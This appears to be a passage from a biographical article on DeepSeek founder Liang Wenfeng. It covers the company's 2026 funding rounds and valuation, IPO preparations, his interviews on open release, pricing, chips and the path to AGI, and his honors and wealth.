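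After a brief pause, DeepSeek planned to sign the new round in late August, raising about 50 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of around 500 billion. Strong demand led it to raise the target twice, according to 刘's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面* (2026). The round ended in October at about 105.5 billion yuan, more than twice the size of the first, with 31 investors. Tencent put in another 10 billion and CATL put in 10 billion. State money made up 27% of the total, and the investors included China Mobile and China Telecom.

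DeepSeek has not confirmed the amount raised, and published estimates of the company's value differ. Hindustan Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s wealth hits $55 billion after fresh funding* (2026) gives about $86 billion after a funding round of 100 billion yuan. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* gives 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion).

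The public company register helps to explain the gap, because it shows that the new partnership owns 17.265% of DeepSeek. If investors paid 100 billion yuan for that stake, the whole company is worth about 579 billion yuan ($86 billion). If they paid 105.5 billion, it is worth about 611 billion yuan ($91 billion). The lower estimate therefore probably comes from rounding down the amount raised. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, based on details of the deal, puts the round at nearly $16 billion. That also fits 105.5 billion yuan better, so about $91 billion is the better estimate.

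The second round diluted Liang's stake but did little to reduce his control. His stake fell from 81.65% in June to 67.4% in November, almost exactly the drop expected if he bought none of the new shares. He still holds just over two-thirds, so he can change the charter alone. He also votes the new partnership's 17.3%, which brings his total to nearly 85%. Tencent has paid 20 billion yuan over the two rounds for roughly 3.6% of the company and has no votes.

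### Plans for a listing

Reports that DeepSeek was preparing to go public began in July 2026, a month after it first took outside money. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* reported that the company wanted to list in mainland China in 2027 and would apply at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, depending on when its accounts were ready.

In September Reuters reported that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities, China's largest brokerage, to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO*, 2026). CITIC was already examining DeepSeek's books, but the two had not signed the agreement that starts the coaching period Chinese companies must complete before they apply to list. CITIC has since invested in DeepSeek, with a share of the second round worth about 8 billion yuan.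 Later in September DeepSeek appointed its first chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, a former partner at the venture capital firm Hillhouse Ventures. By mid-November there was no report of an application.

Even after a listing, first-round investors would have to hold their shares until 2031 under the five-year rule, although newer investors may get a three-year lock-up, according to 华尔街见闻's *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* (2026). A listing would also force DeepSeek to publish audited accounts for the first time. The figures so far come from press reports, which give revenue of 475 million yuan for the first seven months of 2026 and a net loss of 715 million. At that rate, its annual revenue would be about 814 million yuan. Investors valued DeepSeek at roughly 750 times that amount in the autumn.

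## Public statements, official standing and honors

On 20 May 2026, Liang spoke online for nearly four hours to DeepSeek's first investors, before they had paid. A transcript leaked in July. His two other long statements about DeepSeek are interviews with Yu, from May 2023 and July 2024. Together, the three statements show which of his ideas lasted as the company grew and which did not.

### May 2023: why a hedge fund should build AGI

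When Yu asked why a quantitative fund wanted to build large language models, Liang answered that AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could attempt next, so "for us it was a question of how, not why". He was motivated by curiosity and wanted to test the conjecture that thought is made of language: "You think you're thinking, but you're actually weaving language in your head." If that is right, a system that learns from text could become something like a human mind.

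He admitted that he probably could not find a commercial reason for the work. Copying an existing model took only a few training runs, he said, but research took many experiments and comparisons, so it required more chips and better people. High-Flyer's research budget would help pay for it, and he could also redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan the firm gave to charity each year.

Liang hired for ability over experience. He argued that an experienced person says at once how to do a job, while a beginner has to keep working at it and ends up with a solution that fits current conditions. This makes sense in a field where methods change every year or two. His evidence came from one firm, High-Flyer, and he told Yu he couldn't say that hiring this way was the secret of its success.

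### July 2024: originality, openness and chips

Liang talked much more about China in his second interview with Yu, which took place after DeepSeek's V2 had started a price war. He said Chinese companies had spent 30 years waiting for better technology to arrive from abroad and making their money from applications. He argued that China should now "gradually become a contributor instead of freeriding".

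He also estimated that the best Chinese models needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones. Weaker model designs and training methods doubled the requirement, and learning less from the same data doubled it again. He gave no measurements, but the estimate explains why DeepSeek redesigned its models when most Chinese companies were copying Meta's Llama. If a company cannot buy enough chips, halving the computing its models need helps as much as doubling its supply of chips.

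Asked whether DeepSeek would stop publishing its models, as OpenAI had done, Liang said, "We will not change to closed source." He thought secrecy gave only a temporary lead and had not stopped others from catching up with OpenAI. He saw DeepSeek's lasting advantage as its team, which learned by doing the work. In his view, the company lost nothing by publishing and earned the respect of researchers, which helped with hiring.

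Liang said DeepSeek's problem was the American ban on shipments of advanced chips. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said. He thought AGI might take two, five or ten years. DeepSeek was betting on three routes to it: mathematics and code, natural language, and multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text). Mathematics and code appealed to him because, as in the game of Go, a program can check the result and a model can teach itself. Six months later, DeepSeek's R1 model learned to reason from problems of this kind.

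### How reliable is the 2026 transcript?

Yu published both interviews under her own name. The text of the May 2026 meeting is less well sourced. The Chinese business site Huxiu warned in *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* (2026) that speech-recognition software had produced the text and an AI program had tidied it, without marking who was speaking. Huxiu had no recording to check it against. Feng reported in *Low profile, high AI ambition* (2026) that DeepSeek did not confirm the text.

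Li and Wen (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, reported for National Business Daily that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the content. The investor is unnamed but would have been in a position to know, which is one good reason to trust the content.

In some versions of the transcript, Liang describes "not open-sourcing" as a concession that DeepSeek makes to others. Wu (2026), in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*, suspects a transcription error, since Liang defends open release throughout the meeting. Wu is almost certainly right, because DeepSeek concedes something by giving models away, not by withholding them. The arguments Liang repeats often are therefore much safer to rely on than any single phrase or figure.

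### Restraint and the ten-month rule

Liang's main theme in 2026 was restraint, which he called a strategy. AI might one day account for 10% of the world's economic output, he said, and nobody could keep all of that. A company that aims to take 5% will lose to an equally good one that is content with 1%, which will lose to one that wants 0.1%. This continues until the share is too small for a company to survive on. The argument is ordinary price competition, and it depends on the products being close substitutes. A company with a clearly better model could charge more for as long as its lead lasted.

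He applied the idea to DeepSeek's API, the paid service through which other companies' software uses its models. DeepSeek sets the price so that income from a new server covers the cost of the hardware in ten months. Liang equated this with about sixfold profit but did not show the calculation. It works if the hardware lasts five years, which is an assumption:

- A server costs 1 million yuan and earns 100,000 yuan a month, so it pays for itself in ten months.
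- In five years, or 60 months, it earns 6 million yuan, six times its cost.
- In three years, or 36 months, it would earn only 3.6 million.

Later in the meeting Liang said that Nvidia chips could be written off over about five years and Huawei's over three at most, so five years is a reasonable guess for a company that mostly uses Nvidia. The sixfold figure is revenue, and the profit after paying for the server is five times its cost. Running costs barely change this, since Liang had told Yu in 2023 that electricity and maintenance came to about 1% of the hardware cost a year. The calculation assumes that the server stays busy and prices hold for five years, which is optimistic in a market known for price wars. Liang himself expected the multiple to fall to three or four.

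An earlier figure from DeepSeek is similar. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, an analysis from August 2026, cites the company's February 2025 estimate that R1's API brought in $562,027 on an average day, at a profit of 545%. That must be a percentage of cost, because profit cannot exceed revenue, so the estimate implies revenue of about 6.5 times cost.

The rule also explains why Liang thought he could afford to give the models away. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and sell the same service, but he believed that rivals ran the models far less efficiently. Suppose a batch of work costs DeepSeek 1 yuan and it charges 6. A rival whose costs are 7 yuan cannot compete. If DeepSeek charged 100 yuan, a rival with costs of 20 could undercut it and still make a large profit. Open release is therefore safe for DeepSeek only while its prices stay fairly close to its costs.

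He said DeepSeek's strongest model would probably be open too, because he saw no advantage in closing it. This was a little weaker than his unqualified promise in 2024.

One listener objected that recovering the cost in ten months was too profitable. Liang agreed that there was room to cut prices, but said that lower prices would hardly increase use and that doubling prices would nearly double revenue. If so, DeepSeek is giving up a good deal of income. In 2024, however, he had described its margin as small. Either costs have since fallen much faster than prices or he was counting different costs, and he did not explain which. The return on servers also leaves out research and salaries, so it can be high even when the company as a whole loses money, as DeepSeek reportedly did in the first seven months of 2026.

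Liang was more hopeful about sales than the reported figures justify. He told investors that business customers might bring in a few hundred million US dollars in 2026. Reported revenue for seven months is about $70 million.

### A staff that directs half its own time

In 2024 Liang called DeepSeek "entirely bottom-up". Anyone could use the training cluster without approval, and people chose their own collaborators. By 2026 he was saying that shared projects, such as preparing a major release, came from the top and should take no more than half of anyone's time. Researchers could spend the rest on whatever interested them, and they rarely worked overtime. He argued that people under constant pressure do not have good research ideas, and that a company with few projects does not need long hours.

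The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, an English translation of the investors' questions and his answers, quotes him as saying that half of the core researchers were labelling data, slowly preparing good examples for a model to learn from. He was also starting to give some departments a formal hierarchy because the company had grown too large to run without one.

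Liang said that his only essential interest was keeping the team together, and that if nobody left, DeepSeek would certainly reach AGI sooner or later. He gave no argument that a stable team would be enough.

### From agents to AI that improves itself

Liang described progress towards AGI as a series of steps, each building on the one before. The step for 2025 was chain of thought, the written reasoning that R1 uses. The step for 2026 was agents, which use software to carry out tasks. Continual learning would come next, then AI that develops its own successors, and finally robots.

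Continual learning means a model keeps learning from experience after its main training is over. Liang compared it to how a new employee learns. After two months at a company, an employee told to "ask Xiao Wang to come over" knows who Xiao Wang is and where to find him. Today's AI needs someone to supply this information each time. He claimed that AI already outperforms people when it has complete instructions and background, but that nobody can write down everything an employee picks up in two months.

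A model that could learn in this way could do research and build the next model, which would build a better one. Liang called this a singularity but expected progress to speed up gradually as AI helped more with the research. DeepSeek had already made this its priority, and the first purpose of its next model was to be useful to the company's own developers. Robots came last because AI could by then do most of the design work.

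Continual learning is the weak point. Liang said that nobody had found a method that really worked, and that DeepSeek had many promising ideas but no solution. Wu adds that remembering experience is not the same as posing a worthwhile research question, so a model could learn continually and still need people to direct it. Liang did not address this objection, and told investors that AI already had good taste and intuition.

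Multimodality had become a lower priority for him since 2024, when it was one of the three main bets. He now called it a component that products needed but that was outside the main line of progress in intelligence. This brought him closer to the idea about language he had described to Yu in 2023.

### What changed: money and chips

Liang had never rejected all outside money, although Wu calls DeepSeek's first funding round a reversal of Liang's rule against it. In 2023 Liang told Yu that he was talking to possible funders but found venture capital firms a poor fit. In 2024 he ruled out raising money, but only in the short term. The investors of June 2026 gave him terms that suited research, accepting a five-year wait and no votes.

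The larger change was in how much computing power he thought he needed. He told the investors that, by his own estimates, the biggest American models used about 800 billion parameters for each token, against tens of billions in China. He said that training a model of that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, and that even the entire 50 billion yuan from the first round would not pay for it. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's older H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two.

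Money had become a problem, although chips were still the tighter limit. Liang said he would gladly spend the entire funding round on chips within six months but did not expect to find enough for sale. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, which he considered equivalent to only 4,000 Nvidia chips. He bought them mainly to help Huawei improve its software, and predicted that within a year nobody would doubt that Chinese chips were practical to use. He expected the shortage of these chips to last longer, perhaps until 2028.

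ChinaTalk also quotes him as saying that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that larger Chinese companies therefore need Huawei's more. The remark would matter a great deal if he meant American export controls, but he did not name the rules. A one-syllable transcription error in Chinese could also have changed "compliant" to "noncompliant". The context favours "noncompliant", but an unconfirmed machine transcript is not enough to establish that DeepSeek broke any rule.

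### AI risk

ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting, and suggests that Liang may be less worried than others about where the race could lead. That is possible, but the omission is weak evidence for it, because he was speaking to people who wanted to know about chips, revenue and timing.

In 2023 Liang said that he did not want a few people and companies to monopolise AI technology. In 2024 he said that even driving a taxi might soon no longer be a way to earn a living. At the 2026 meeting he said that AI with continual learning "could replace everyone under heaven", in Wu's translation. He presented this as a technical milestone and did not say whether he welcomed it.

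DeepSeek's clearest public warning came from Chen Deli, a senior researcher, rather than from Liang. Chen represented the company in November 2025 at the government-organised World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The conference brought together six well-known Chinese technology companies, and the other five sent their chief executives. According to RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025), Chen expected AI to start taking over some people's work in five to ten years and possibly the rest in ten to 20. He said that technology companies should then act as society's "defender". Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss* reports that he also wanted AI companies to tell the public which jobs could go first. Chen spoke of his own pessimism, and nothing shows whether Liang shares it.

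*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a set of voluntary AI Safety Commitments in December 2024. The signatories agreed to test their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and set up security teams. The commitments put less emphasis on setting limits that no model may cross than a similar international agreement signed in Seoul the same year. It is not established whether Liang has personally signed any statement on AI risk.

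### Meetings with Li Qiang and Xi Jinping

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, Liang attended a meeting at which Premier Li Qiang asked for comments on the draft Government Work Report, the premier's annual policy statement. Senior officials had therefore noticed him before R1 made him famous abroad. On 17 February he was among the entrepreneurs at a televised meeting with President Xi Jinping. Nine months later, that was still his last public appearance, according to *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* (Thorbecke, 2025).

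Both occasions gave him recognition but no government post. Beijing has since presented DeepSeek as a symbol of Chinese technology holding out against American sanctions, and in ChinaTalk's view Liang has partly settled into the role of national champion. At the May meeting he spoke of a historic mission to make Chinese chips usable. He also said that DeepSeek had to support itself because the government would not give him "a single cent". State investors have since bought shares in both funding rounds. He was right that the money was not a gift, but the state now has a direct interest in the company's success.

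### Honors and wealth

Three publications honored Liang in 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. In August, TIME put him on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI, and Fortune included him among the most powerful people in business. In December, *Nature* named him as the disruptive figure behind DeepSeek's model in Nature's 10, its annual list of people behind the year's main developments in science. All three lists are chosen by editors and reflect his prominence; none is a scientific prize for a particular discovery.

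In October 2026, Liang ranked seventh on the Hurun list of China's richest people. Bloomberg estimated his fortune at about $16.7 billion before the first funding round, $36 billion in July and $55 billion in November.

Most of that is DeepSeek stock, which has no market price. If the company were worth $86 billion, his 67.4% stake would be worth about $58 billion. That is slightly more than Bloomberg's figure for his whole fortune, so Bloomberg probably applied a discount or counted fewer shares. Each $10 billion change in DeepSeek's value changes the value of his stake by nearly $7 billion. He could not easily turn much of it into cash without giving up some control of the company.
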